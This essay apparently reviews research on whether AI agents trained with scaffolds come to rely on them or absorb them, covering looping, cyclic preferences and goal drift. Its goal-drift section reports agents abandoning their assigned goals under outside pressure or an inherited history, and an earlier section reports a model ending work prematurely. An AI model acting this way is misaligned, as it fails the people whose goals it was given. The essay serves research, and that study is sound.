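But models don't follow every bad plan. Liu and colleagues also moved the patch ahead of the reproduction step. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order and solved 196 bugs, compared with 191 under the standard plan. Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first, following a habit from training instead of the written plan.

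*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) also finds that agents often depart from a plan in their context, especially when the plan is long. In one example, an executor that used the plan's structure to control the order of work completed all 13 parts as prescribed. A scaffold can enforce a plan this way even if the model hasn't learned to follow it.

Liu and colleagues recommend training models to follow the plans they receive instead of building particular workflows into them. This would make models more adaptable when the plan is good. On the reliance view, however, a model trained this way might lose the habits that now protect it from a bad plan.

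### Agents trained with help and tested without it

The most direct evidence of learned reliance concerns skills rather than plans. A skill is a package of written instructions that an agent can load when needed, for example to review code. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained models on successful runs in which the agent had loaded a skill. They kept the loading step and the instructions in the training data for one version and deleted both for another, leaving only the work that followed.

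They then took 348 recorded tasks, cut each one off just before the agent loaded a skill, and withheld the skill's content. The table shows how often each model still tried to load a skill.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 33.6% |
| Skills kept in the training data | 44.5% | 59.5% |
| Skills removed from the training data | 2.6% | 0.9% |

Both models that trained with the skills became much more likely to look for help that wasn't there. The quality of the larger model's work also fell by 0.37 points on a five-point scale compared with before training. This meets the definition of reliance, since training with the support left the model worse off without it.

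The smaller model also tried to load skills more often, but its work improved by 0.42 points, so it had learned something useful as well as the habit of trying to load skills. The test may also exaggerate the harm, because each model had at most three turns and an attempt to load a skill could use up one of them.

A model that does better with support hasn't necessarily become worse at working without it. In *PATS* (2026), an agent trained with written skills succeeded in 34.38% of household tasks when it had the skills and 22.97% when it didn't. Even without them, it did better than an agent trained without skills.

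*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) tests reliance on actual plans in robot systems where a planner proposes target positions and a second model, the executor, moves the robot. In one design, erasing every target position from the plan had no effect on the success rate, so the executor had learned to work without them. In another, erasing the positions lowered the success rate by 7.4 points, while the executor still responded to most changes in what its camera showed. In a third, the executor depended so heavily on the planned movement that it made too little use of its camera to correct errors, and it succeeded only 15% of the time even with the plan intact.

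These systems were all trained with plans, but the outcome depended on how the executor received the plan. A coding model could similarly learn to ignore its plan file, use it alongside the test results, or follow it even when the tests show it is wrong.

None of these experiments gives a trained coding agent a stale plan, such as a feature list that still marks a feature as passing after a later edit has broken it. A developer could test for reliance by training one copy of a model with a plan file that is always correct and another with a file that is sometimes missing or out of date. The developer would then test both copies with a correct file, a stale file and no file. If the reliance view is right, the copies should do about equally well with the correct file, but the copy trained on always-correct files should do clearly worse than the other with a stale file or no file.

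## The case that models absorb the support and stop needing it

Training with support can also leave a model able to work without it. On this view, a scaffold helps a weak model produce good episodes, training on those episodes makes the same behaviour more likely, and the developer can then remove the scaffold. Even in the experiments on reliance, one model that had trained with written skills performed better without them than it had before training.

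### How support gives training something to reward

*PATS* gives an example of support breaking a loop during training. An agent in ALFWorld had to take a cup from a refrigerator, heat it in a microwave and put it back. Without support, all eight attempts failed because the agent kept taking the cup out and putting it back cold. With written skills in its context, the agent used the microwave and succeeded in two of eight attempts.

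Eight failures provide no training signal, but two successes among eight attempts do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 15% when the success rate p is 0.02 and 90% when p is 0.25. It falls back to 15% when p is 0.98, so support that makes nearly every attempt succeed leaves the model as little to learn from as no support. Developers therefore have a reason to reduce support as the model improves, even if they aren't worried about reliance.

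### Training with skills and testing without them

*PATS* first tested absorption in a small experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B. One copy of the model trained with ten written rules in its context, and another without them. Both then attempted 16 household tasks that neither had trained on.

The first copy succeeded in 22.97% of attempts without its skills and 34.38% with them. The second copy, tested without the rules, succeeded in 17.66%. If these differences are real, the model absorbed some of the support but still gained 11 points when it had it. The evidence for absorption is weak, because the first copy's 5-point advantage without the rules is smaller than the variation between training runs.

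A second measurement compared the probability the model assigned to successful responses with and without the rules in its context. After 50 training steps, the gap between the two had shrunk by 38%. The model had become more likely to produce the guided behaviour without the rules, at least in the two games that supplied the responses.

The full method adjusts the skills during training. In the household tasks, a separate model adds skills for a type of task while the agent's success rate is below 30%, revises them as the agent improves, and starts merging or deleting them at 85%. One skill was an instruction to heat an object before putting it in a receptacle. Its wording was looser by step 100, and it was gone by step 150.

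The table compares this method with SkillRL, an earlier method that keeps a library of skills for the agent. It shows each method's success on 140 household tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Training | Tested with skills | Tested without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SkillRL | 71.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Adjusted skills | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SkillRL | 91.4% | 84.8% |
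| Qwen2.5-7B | Adjusted skills | 90.0% | 89.3% |

The smaller SkillRL model lost 24.5 points when its skills were removed, while the models trained with adjusted skills lost almost nothing. A model can therefore come to rely on the same kind of support or absorb it, depending on how the developer manages it. The smaller model also seems to have learned something from the skills, since a copy with the same preparation but no skills during reinforcement learning reached only 73.6%.

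The most helpful skills for doing a task weren't the best ones for training. A ready-made library of 55 skills raised the agent's immediate success at every checkpoint tested. But when training began with that library, the final model succeeded in only 70.2% of tasks without skills. (This version also had room for a larger library, so the starting skills may not explain the whole difference.)

In tests without skills, the loop rate measured in *PATS* also fell, from 0.113 before reinforcement learning to 0.011 after 40 steps. *PATS* has no matching measurement for a model trained without skills, so ordinary reinforcement learning could have produced the same drop.

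### A rescue that starts again from the beginning

When a scaffold breaks an agent out of a loop and the agent then succeeds, training can fail to correct the looping, because the reward reinforces it along with the actions that led to success.

*Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) restarts failed tasks instead of trying to save a failing episode. The agent makes eight attempts at a task under its original scaffold. If all eight fail, a router of several language models picks eight specialized scaffolds from a pool of 19, and the agent's model restarts the task under each. The new attempts replace the failed ones in training.

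Each specialized scaffold is a variant of the original designed to prevent particular failures. One reminds the agent to read every page of a list of results. Another warns it when only three steps remain, so that it saves one for submitting its answer.

If all eight original attempts end in loops, discarding them loses nothing because they provided no training signal. If three of the new attempts then succeed, training favors the actions in those three over the actions in the five that failed. The old loops are not part of any successful episode. When even one original attempt succeeds, the rescue doesn't start, and the failures still count against the actions that led to them.

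A specialized scaffold could still hide mistakes within a new attempt. Training also makes the good actions more likely in contexts with the extra reminders, so the model has to carry the behaviour over to contexts without them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their models under the original scaffold. The table shows average success for Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with everyday apps (AppWorld), software repair (SWE-Gym) and databases (DBBench).

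| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Original scaffold only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Original scaffold, with a second set of attempts after eight failures | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Original scaffold and four specialized ones on every task | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Specialized scaffolds after eight failures | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

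Extra attempts alone explain little of the improvement (third row), and variety alone doesn't explain it either (fourth row). The specialized scaffolds helped most when training used them only on tasks the agent couldn't otherwise solve.

On AppWorld, the untrained agent ran repeated code in 15.4% of episodes, according to a language model used as a judge. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 30.1%, even though the agent solved more tasks. After training with rescues instead, it fell to 9.8%. Some of these repeats may have returned new information, but the comparison suggests that rewarding success can increase repetition, and that well-chosen support during training can reduce it even after the support is removed.

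The model again absorbed only part of the support. Letting the router choose the best scaffold for each task raised average success on AppWorld by 13.5 points over the original scaffold before training, and by 4.6 points after it. Zhang and colleagues also found that their model kept its lead over the ordinarily trained one under Claude Code and OpenClaw, though it did less well than under its original scaffold.

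### What the weights can hold

A developer can also train the unsupported behaviour directly. In *SIRI* (2026), the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher chooses an action y⁺ with a skill in its context, and training then raises

log π(y⁺ | x⁻)

where x⁻ is the same context without the skill. The method uses only skills that improved the agent's results. This puts the training pressure on exactly the situation the agent will face later, so absorption depends less on the model generalizing from one context to another.

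Liu and colleagues, whose models kept trying to load missing skills, got a similar effect by deleting the skills from the recorded episodes used for training. When the models then worked without access to the skills, Qwen3-8B's work quality rose by 1.23 points on a five-point scale and Qwen2.5-72B's by 0.45. Both models did better than copies trained on episodes that kept the skills.

Models can keep referring to instructions that have been removed from their context. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) attributes this to the successful runs they imitate, which contain such references. For Qwen3.5-4B in a simulated shop, rewriting the sentences with these references or leaving them out of the training loss cut the rate of such references from 46.0% to 3.4% without reducing task success.

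*SkillScaffold* (2026) reports larger gains on tasks that had benefited from skills early in training. At later checkpoints, with the skills switched off, success on these tasks had risen by 16.6 to 65.0 points across four task sets. But these were training tasks, which a model usually gets better at with or without skills, so the gains don't measure absorption alone.

A model's weights can store a general procedure, but not facts about a project it has never seen. Liu and colleagues tested this with skills that contain private information or instructions for a particular system. The original Qwen2.5-72B chose to load such a skill in 65.4% of cases. After training only on episodes with the skills deleted, it did so in 7.0%, and so was likely to act without information it needed. When the training also included episodes with their skills intact, one for every four edited ones, the rate returned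 to 65.8%, but the model improved less on tasks that called for a general procedure.

The same distinction applies to plan files. Training can teach a model to test a feature before marking it as finished, but it can't teach the model which of the 200 features in today's project have passed. A model that has learned to plan still needs to read the file at the start of a new session.

### Parts that Anthropic removed

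Anthropic's scaffolds show how support can become unnecessary from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summarizing the history didn't solve the problem, so the scaffold cleared the context completely and started a new session with a file describing the state of the work.

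The habit largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped these resets from its three-agent design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight" for the newer model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the application only at the end of a build.

In a test of this simpler scaffold, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a program for making music. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a record button that didn't record. Anthropic kept both the evaluator and the planner. It had earlier tried cutting many parts at once, but the result didn't perform as well as the original scaffold, so it switched to removing parts one at a time.

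Anthropic has also cut back Claude Code, its coding agent. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026) reports that this version turned off the to-do tool by default. Willison, a programmer who took notes at a talk with the Claude Code team, writes that the agent's standing instructions had recently shrunk by 80%. According to his notes, lists of things not to do can make the newest models' results worse.

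A developer's experience across model versions doesn't show what caused the change, because versions can differ in size, data and training methods. Anthropic does not attribute the change to training with resets in its account. Opus 4.5 may have handled long contexts better for other reasons, or Anthropic may have trained it specifically not to stop early. To test for absorption, a developer would have to train one copy of a model with resets and another without them, then compare how the two perform without resets.

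Removing old support also doesn't mean that models will eventually need none. Anthropic expects useful scaffolds to change as models improve, because a better model can attempt tasks that were previously out of reach. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) found something similar in image generators. The trained generator did slightly better without skills than the original did with them, and a new set of skills then raised its average score further.

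### When a model is too small to absorb its scaffold

Some scaffolds may do more computation than the model inside them can reproduce alone. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this with a model in a search scaffold, which they call the teacher. They trained a student on transcripts of the teacher's searches and had it work alone.

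The first experiments tested tiny models, with 0.68 million parameters, on writing correctly nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. One scaffold undid steps that made a valid solution less likely. Another used A*, a search method that explores the most promising position in its queue first.

Student models the same size as the model inside the scaffold never matched their teachers. Those that started from the trained model performed about as well as that model did without a scaffold. Using twenty times as many transcripts made almost no difference.

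Gai and colleagues then tried three changes that could close the gap:

- **Larger students.** With the backtracking scaffold, the largest students overtook their teachers. With A*, the gap shrank from 0.65 to 0.13, but no student closed it.
- **A simpler scaffold.** When the scaffold only deleted the last four symbols after an error and let the model try again, a same-size student roughly matched its teacher on familiar kinds of bracket sequences. On unfamiliar ones it remained behind.
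- **Longer reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model without a scaffold matched the scaffolded version once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps.

The student in the simpler case had absorbed only part of the scaffold. It learned to write a marker when it needed to go back, but a program still deleted the four symbols. A coding agent might similarly learn when to undo an edit but still need Git to restore the old file exactly.

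The gap also appeared in competition mathematics. A scaffold made 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B, combined the attempts into new solutions, and reached 43.6% accuracy, while students of the same size levelled off near 36%. A student with four billion parameters closed the gap. But a larger model is usually better at mathematics to begin with, so its higher score doesn't prove that it learned the scaffold's method.

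### The graph-search argument

Gai and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption from complexity theory, some student models can't reproduce what a scaffold does. Their example is checking whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets.

The model can easily check whether a street leads from one place to another by looking it up on the map. The scaffold sends the model many such questions and keeps two lists, one of places reached and one of places to explore next. Suppose the streets run from S to A, S to B, B to S, A to C, and C to T, and the question is whether T can be reached from S.

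| Round | Explore from | New places | All places reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A, B | S, A, B |
| 2 | A, B | C | S, A, B, C |
| 3 | C | T | S, A, B, C, T |

In round 2, the scaffold ignores the street from B back to S because S is already on the list. The list stops the search from going in circles, as a repetition detector does for an agent. With N places, the scaffold needs at most N² questions.

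A student without the scaffold has to answer from the map alone. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of rounds of calculation before each word, however large the map is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, its calculations belong to a class called TC⁰, which covers what circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of parts that grows only polynomially with the input.

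The route problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. If a TC⁰ circuit could solve every route problem, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that it doesn't, but no one has proved this, and the result depends on it.

A little written reasoning doesn't help. If a student reads n symbols and writes log₂ n symbols, each 0 or 1, there are only about n possible texts, and a circuit can check them all at once with two extra layers. For an input of a million symbols, the text would be about 20 symbols long. The proof doesn't cover much longer reasoning, because there are then too many possible texts to check this way.

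The theorem is also about solving every map as maps grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out success on maps of ordinary size. It applies to a student that must answer after little or no reasoning, but the agents in *PATS* and *Harness-S* could still act, see the result and act again after losing their extra support. Their progress therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Are loop checks and plan keeping simple enough to absorb?

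Most loop checks resemble the simple lookup more than the search, though this is an inference, since Gai and colleagues don't test repetition detectors or plan files. To tell whether the next call repeats an earlier one, a model has to compare it with the calls in its history, which it can do all at once, just as it can look up a street on a map. It is harder to predict whether the call will return something new, for instance because an edit has changed the test results. DeLoop's results also suggest that a model can learn much of this without growing larger, though part of the improvement came from stopping sooner.

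Other parts of a scaffold would be harder to absorb, or impossible.

| What the scaffold does | What the model would need | Prospect of absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a call that is still in the history | A comparison with earlier calls | Good |
| Shows the next unfinished task | The habit of reading the list and choosing from it | Good for the habit, but the list must remain |
| Remembers a call deleted from the history | Information it no longer has | None, unless it can recover the information |
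| Returns to abandoned plans and explores them further | A growing record and a search through it | Poor for a small model with little room to reason |

A model can absorb the job of keeping to one plan much more easily than the job of searching among many. An agent that follows a feature list has to find the next entry and resist distractions. An orchestrator that compares dozens of half-explored designs and returns to the best is doing something closer to A* search.

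Checking a large set of preferences for cycles can be a graph search too. If each preference is an arrow from the worse option to the better one, a cycle is a path that returns to its starting point. A cycle among three designs is easy to see, but a model might miss one among thousands of options if it has little room to reason. An agent can avoid the search by giving every option a single fixed score and always preferring the higher one, because a score that rises at every step can't return to its starting value.

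## What loops and steady behaviour show about a model's preferences

Looping is weak evidence that an agent's preferences are incoherent, because loops have several causes that don't involve preferences. If an agent has learned to work steadily, that is also only weak evidence of coherent preferences, since its context, its instructions or a plan it keeps to can make it steady while its preferences stay cyclic.

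### Loops from a lost record

In CodeGym tests by Chen and colleagues, compressing the history raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 29.0% to 57.3%. Once the history passed 4,096 tokens, the scaffold kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced the rest with a summary written by the same model. Lowering the threshold to 2,048 tokens raised the loop rate to 64.7%.

Long episodes trigger compression more often and also give an agent more chances to loop, so the fairest way to compare loop rates with and without compression is on the same tasks. On the 139 tasks where compression occurred for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it looped in 33.1% of episodes without compression and 61.9% with compression.

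The missing record is a likely reason for the repeated calls, since deleting the record of the latest call raised immediate repeats from 3.3% to 48.8%. The model, task and available actions were the same, so a fixed preference for repeating the call can't explain the difference. Even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences would rerun a search if it had no record of the first one.

At 150 points where the agent had looped, Chen and colleagues changed how the context presented the earlier call, but the wording made little difference.

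| What the context contains | How often the model repeated the call |
|---|---|
| The original call and result | 15.3% |
| One line stating that the agent ran the call and what it returned | 17.6% |
| The returned value, without a statement that the agent ran the call | 18.9% |
| No record | 43.3% |

The model apparently needs the result more than it needs to know that it ran the call.

The agent sometimes loops even when its earlier calls are still in context. It repeated such a call in 25.2% of episodes with compressed history, which is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history. In another 32.1% of the compressed episodes, it repeated only calls that the scaffold had already summarized. Compression therefore seems to add loops to a tendency that exists without it.

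Even with the record in view, the agent repeated calls selectively. Chen and colleagues also examined 80 points where an earlier call to the same action had returned something different, so another try was reasonable. The untrained model repeated the call 51.7% of the time at these points, compared with 16.5% at points where a repeat would be a loop.

An agent with cyclic preferences would also tend to switch between options instead of repeating the same call, because it moves to whichever option it prefers to its current one. The closest pattern Chen and colleagues counted was a call's arguments changing from A to B and back to A within three calls, which occurred in only 3.3% of tasks with the full history and 3.4% with compression. They did not count longer cycles, such as A to B to C and back to A, which would be a closer match.

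### Loops that reinforce themselves

Models also loop in their written reasoning, where researchers have studied the causes more closely. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They found that a model's next-word probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop, but the probability of continuing the loop rises as the model repeats the same text.

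They reproduced this in a small transformer they trained to walk through a graph. In one of every thousand training examples, the walk went back and forth between the same two points. This was too rare to noticeably change the model's early choices, but once the model had gone back and forth a few times, its probability of doing so again rose toward 1.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, from long division to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning began to repeat ideas before it repeated wording. These loops typically began when the model kept trying after failing to find a solution, and words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just beforehand. Once a loop began, the model attended mainly to the start of the text and to the most recent words,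 which were by then repetitions, and this made another repeat more likely.

If tool calls work the same way, a refused call could help sustain a loop, because the attempt stays in the agent's history. Clearing the context would remove the text that keeps the loop going. Neither team tested this with tool calls.

### Loops from avoiding a harder step

A model may also repeat an easy step because it hasn't learned which harder step is correct. Of all the causes, this one looks most like a preference. In one example from Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to work out a probability about pairs of letters, but it kept restating how a pair is formed and never finished. The larger model it had been trained to imitate took over just before the final loop and made substantial progress.

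Pipis and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen. Suppose the training examples take an easy step back with probability p and the correct next step with probability 1 − p. The correct step is one of n possibilities, depending on the situation, and the learner can't tell which. It fits the examples best by giving each of the n steps a probability of

(1 − p) / n

while the easy step keeps its probability p. If p is 0.3 and n is 5, each forward step gets 0.14 and the step back gets 0.3. A model that always takes its most probable action will then go back every time, although the examples went back only 30% of the time. If n is 2, each forward step gets 0.35 and the model moves forward.

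The test used a graph in which five paths led from a central point and only one reached the goal. The training walks returned to the start with probability 0.3 at each step. When the trained model always took its most probable action, it often bounced between the start and the center, and it reached the goal only 5.48% of the time. Picking one of the five paths at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. With shorter paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the looping essentially disappeared.

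Mu and colleagues use "preference" to mean a higher score for one action in one situation, and the model prefers going back only in that sense. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it ranks being at the start above reaching the goal.

Loops can appear even when no step is hard to learn. In another version, the training walks were equally likely to take any of the five paths each time. The trained model gave some paths slightly higher probability, and the most likely path stayed the same on 80.46% of consecutive visits to the center, so the model kept trying the same wrong paths. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favor untried paths, the looping stopped. A coding agent that keeps returning to the same failed repair may have a similar bias.

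The two teams disagree on whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they do: at the least random setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion one in 37%. Duan and colleagues found no significant link with size. The results may differ because size reduces one kind of loop and not another. In Duan and colleagues' tests of Qwen3, loops of repeated statements fell from 10.4% of responses in the 8-billion-parameter model to 4.3% in the 32-billion one, while loops of repeated digits in long calculations rose from 18.9% to 26.4%.

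### Loops from unchanged observations

An agent can get stuck when a failed action changes nothing, because nothing it sees suggests a different move. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied this with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has to discover these dependencies within 20 steps.

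In a simulated version of the lockbox, Zenkri and Brock sometimes gave GPT-4o false reports about the results of its actions. With accurate reports, it solved 23.3% of the trials, and about 80% of the trials contained a repeated sequence of three or more actions. When 40% of the reports were false, the success rate was about 2.85 times as high and repeated sequences were about 26% less common. The false reports did not improve the model's knowledge of the lockbox, so the gain probably came from disrupting its repetition, though Zenkri and Brock present this only as a candidate explanation. They ran only 30 trials at each rate of false reports, and GPT-4o is an old model.

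A researcher could distinguish these causes from cyclic preferences by finding out what stops the loop. The table is inferred from the studies above and the definition of cyclic preferences.

| Cause of the loop | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| A lost record | Restoring the earlier result |
| Self-reinforcing repetition | Removing the repeated text from the context |
| Avoidance of a hard step | A hint about the right step, or a more capable model |
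| Unchanged observations | New information after a failed action |
| Cyclic preferences | A plan or rule that prevents switching, while records and hints alone may not help |

### Cycles in models' choices

A more direct way to study preferences is to have a model choose between pairs of options and look for cycles. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this with 23 models of different sizes. The probability of a cycle fell sharply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options. A utility function, which gives each option a single score, also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

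How often cycles occur depends on what the model compares. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge long answers to the same question. GPT-4o's judgements violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested whether eight models respond consistently to trade-offs in six kinds of scenario. One option earned the most points, but the scenario that came with the choice varied in intensity. Intensity had a statistically significant relationship with the choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and the model's estimated switching point fell within the range tested in only 15 of those. These results are weak evidence of incoherence, because a model that always takes the most points ignores intensity but is still consistent.

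### When averages hide the disorder

Averaging a model's answers can make its choices look more coherent than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the morally worse of two acts, such as one that violates loyalty and one that violates fairness. The acts covered seven moral principles, and the six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

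They tested each set in three ways:

- In 60% of the sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking of the principles.
- In 13%, the choices also followed that ranking with a probability of at least 90% for every pair.
- In 22%, the choices could have come from a mixture of several rankings.

The 60% is far above chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set of choices in 400 would fit a single ranking.

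But reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set with Grok, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad. A model that habitually chose the act in a certain position could produce a perfect ranking if the pairs appeared in a consistent order, so transitive choices alone don't prove that a model has preferences.

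When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and these four rankings were nearly identical. For three of the models, the averaged ranking differed from every ranking the model produced in an individual set. The tests used the probabilities of the first word of each answer, with reasoning switched off. The models might choose more consistently if they could reason first.

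### Several orderings in one model

Averaging a model's choices can also produce a cycle even when each choice follows a coherent ranking. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings of designs A, B and C, each a third of the time.

| Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Most common choice | A | B | C |

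On average, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although none of its rankings contains a cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether this happens in seven open models. Each model compared 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 American cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life.

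Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Let p(A, B) be the share of comparisons in which the model chooses A over B. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, then

p(A, C) ≥ max[p(A, B), p(B, C)]

For example, if the model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the condition fails by 0.2, even without a cycle. The test is therefore stricter than counting cycles, which may partly explain why it finds more disorder than *Utility Engineering* does.

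The condition holds if a model has one score for each option and adds independent random noise to each score. Chawla and colleagues found violations too large for this kind of noise to explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even with the wording and order of the options fixed. Some were full cycles. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

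A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. For the moral dilemmas, describing Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking, while describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's took the equivalent of almost five. Chawla and colleagues write that the models behave as if they had several rankings, but do not claim that the rankings exist inside the network. In the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected, an exact mixture fitted only 22% of the sets, so a mixture can improve predictions without fully describing the choices.

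The violations also appeared in comparisons of cities and isotopes, where there is a correct order. A model that gives cyclic answers about half-lives is making factual errors, not expressing a cyclic preference among isotopes. Cycles in moral or aesthetic choices could likewise come from unreliable judgement.

An agent with several coherent rankings could presumably still thrash. If the model in the table picked one of its rankings at random on each turn, it would prefer a different design to its current one on two turns out of three. A plan file that recorded its first choice would keep it working on one design. Each ranking is already coherent, so the file would be making up for a lack of stability.

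### Goal drift and borrowed steadiness

Studies of goal drift measure whether an agent keeps pursuing its assigned goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of either raising profits or cutting emissions. News stories and emails then pressured the agent to pursue the other goal. The drift score compares the agent's investments with and without this pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

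All four agents drifted to some extent. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a short instruction to maximize profits. A more forceful instruction reduced drift significantly. The best agent, a scaffolded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models did much better in *Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026). Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the newer models took over a portfolio and a history from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to its goal across the stock-trading tests.

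An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system instructions to reducing emissions. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to switch. Their behaviour was steady, but their history seems to have kept them pursuing a goal that no longer applied.

A scaffold controls what the model reads at each step, so it can make the model's behaviour steady by supplying a steady history. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that language model agents aren't normal agents. The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so they hold that any apparent persistence comes from the context assembled for it. This is a good reason to doubt that a steady agent has commitments of its own. It doesn't rule out stable preferences stored in the weights, which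 would lead to the same choices whatever history the model had read.

Goal drift is also a poor measure of incoherence. An agent that gives in to emails from investors may rank outcomes consistently while giving weight to investors' wishes, and an agent that never gives in may just be good at following instructions.

None of these studies of choices and goal drift compares copies of one model trained with and without scaffold support. *PATS* and *SkillCore* compare models trained with different kinds of support, but they measure the agents' work, not their preferences.

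### An experiment that could separate the views

A researcher could train copies of one model with different scaffold support and then test them all without it. Every copy would train on the same tasks, for the same number of episodes, with the same reward for success. The original model should loop fairly often and show some cycles in its choices, because a model with cycles in under 1% of cases has almost no room to improve.

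| Copy | Loop rescue in training | Plan file in training | Penalty for flagged loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | No | No | No |
| Rescue | Yes | No | No |
| Plan | No | Yes | No |
| Rescue and plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty | No | No | Yes |

The rescue would break each loop without lowering the reward, and the plan file would always be accurate. The penalty copy tests whether a detector's flags can strengthen the training pressure. Results vary between training runs, so the researcher should train each copy several times.

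The tests would use new tasks, with no rescue and no plan file, and would include the original model for comparison. They would have three measures.

To allow for agents that quit early, the researcher should also compare loop rates at the same stage of each episode, as Chen and colleagues did.

**Reversals without new evidence** include the agent undoing its own work and any switch of design not justified by what it has seen since the earlier choice. People who don't know which copy produced the log should judge the unclear cases.

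A researcher could test for cycles in unrelated choices by having the model compare 20 holidays, which make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The model should see each pair in both orders and in several wordings, and the researcher should check each version for cycles before averaging the results. The model should also compare 20 cities by population. If cycles became equally rare for holidays and cities, training probably made the model's judgement more reliable in general. The researcher could also let the model pay small sums to swap one holiday for another, with all its past swaps in view, and see whether it spends money only to end up with the holiday it started with.

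The views predict different results.

| View | Loops and reversals without support | Cycles in unrelated choices |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks weaken the pressure | The unsupported copy improves, while the rescue copy stays closer to the original model | Fewer in the unsupported copy than in the rescue copy, if task training affects preferences at all |
| A detector strengthens the pressure | The penalty copy loops less than the unsupported copy | Fewer in the penalty copy only if the effect spreads beyond repeated calls |
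| Models come to rely on plans | The plan copy does well with its file but worse than the unsupported copy without it | No clear prediction, because these choices never came with a plan |
| Models absorb the support | The rescue and plan copies do at least as well as the unsupported copy | As few as in the unsupported copy, or fewer, if the lesson is general |

A copy trained with the support may do worse than one trained without it because the support weakened the pressure to learn to stay on course, or because the copy came to rely on the support. Comparing it with the original model helps to tell these explanations apart. If the supported copy performs about as well as the original, training probably taught it little about staying on course. If it performs worse, it has probably learned a habit that fails without the support. The results could also be mixed, for example if a model absorbs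 the plan file's routine but doesn't learn to avoid loops because the scaffold rescues it from them.

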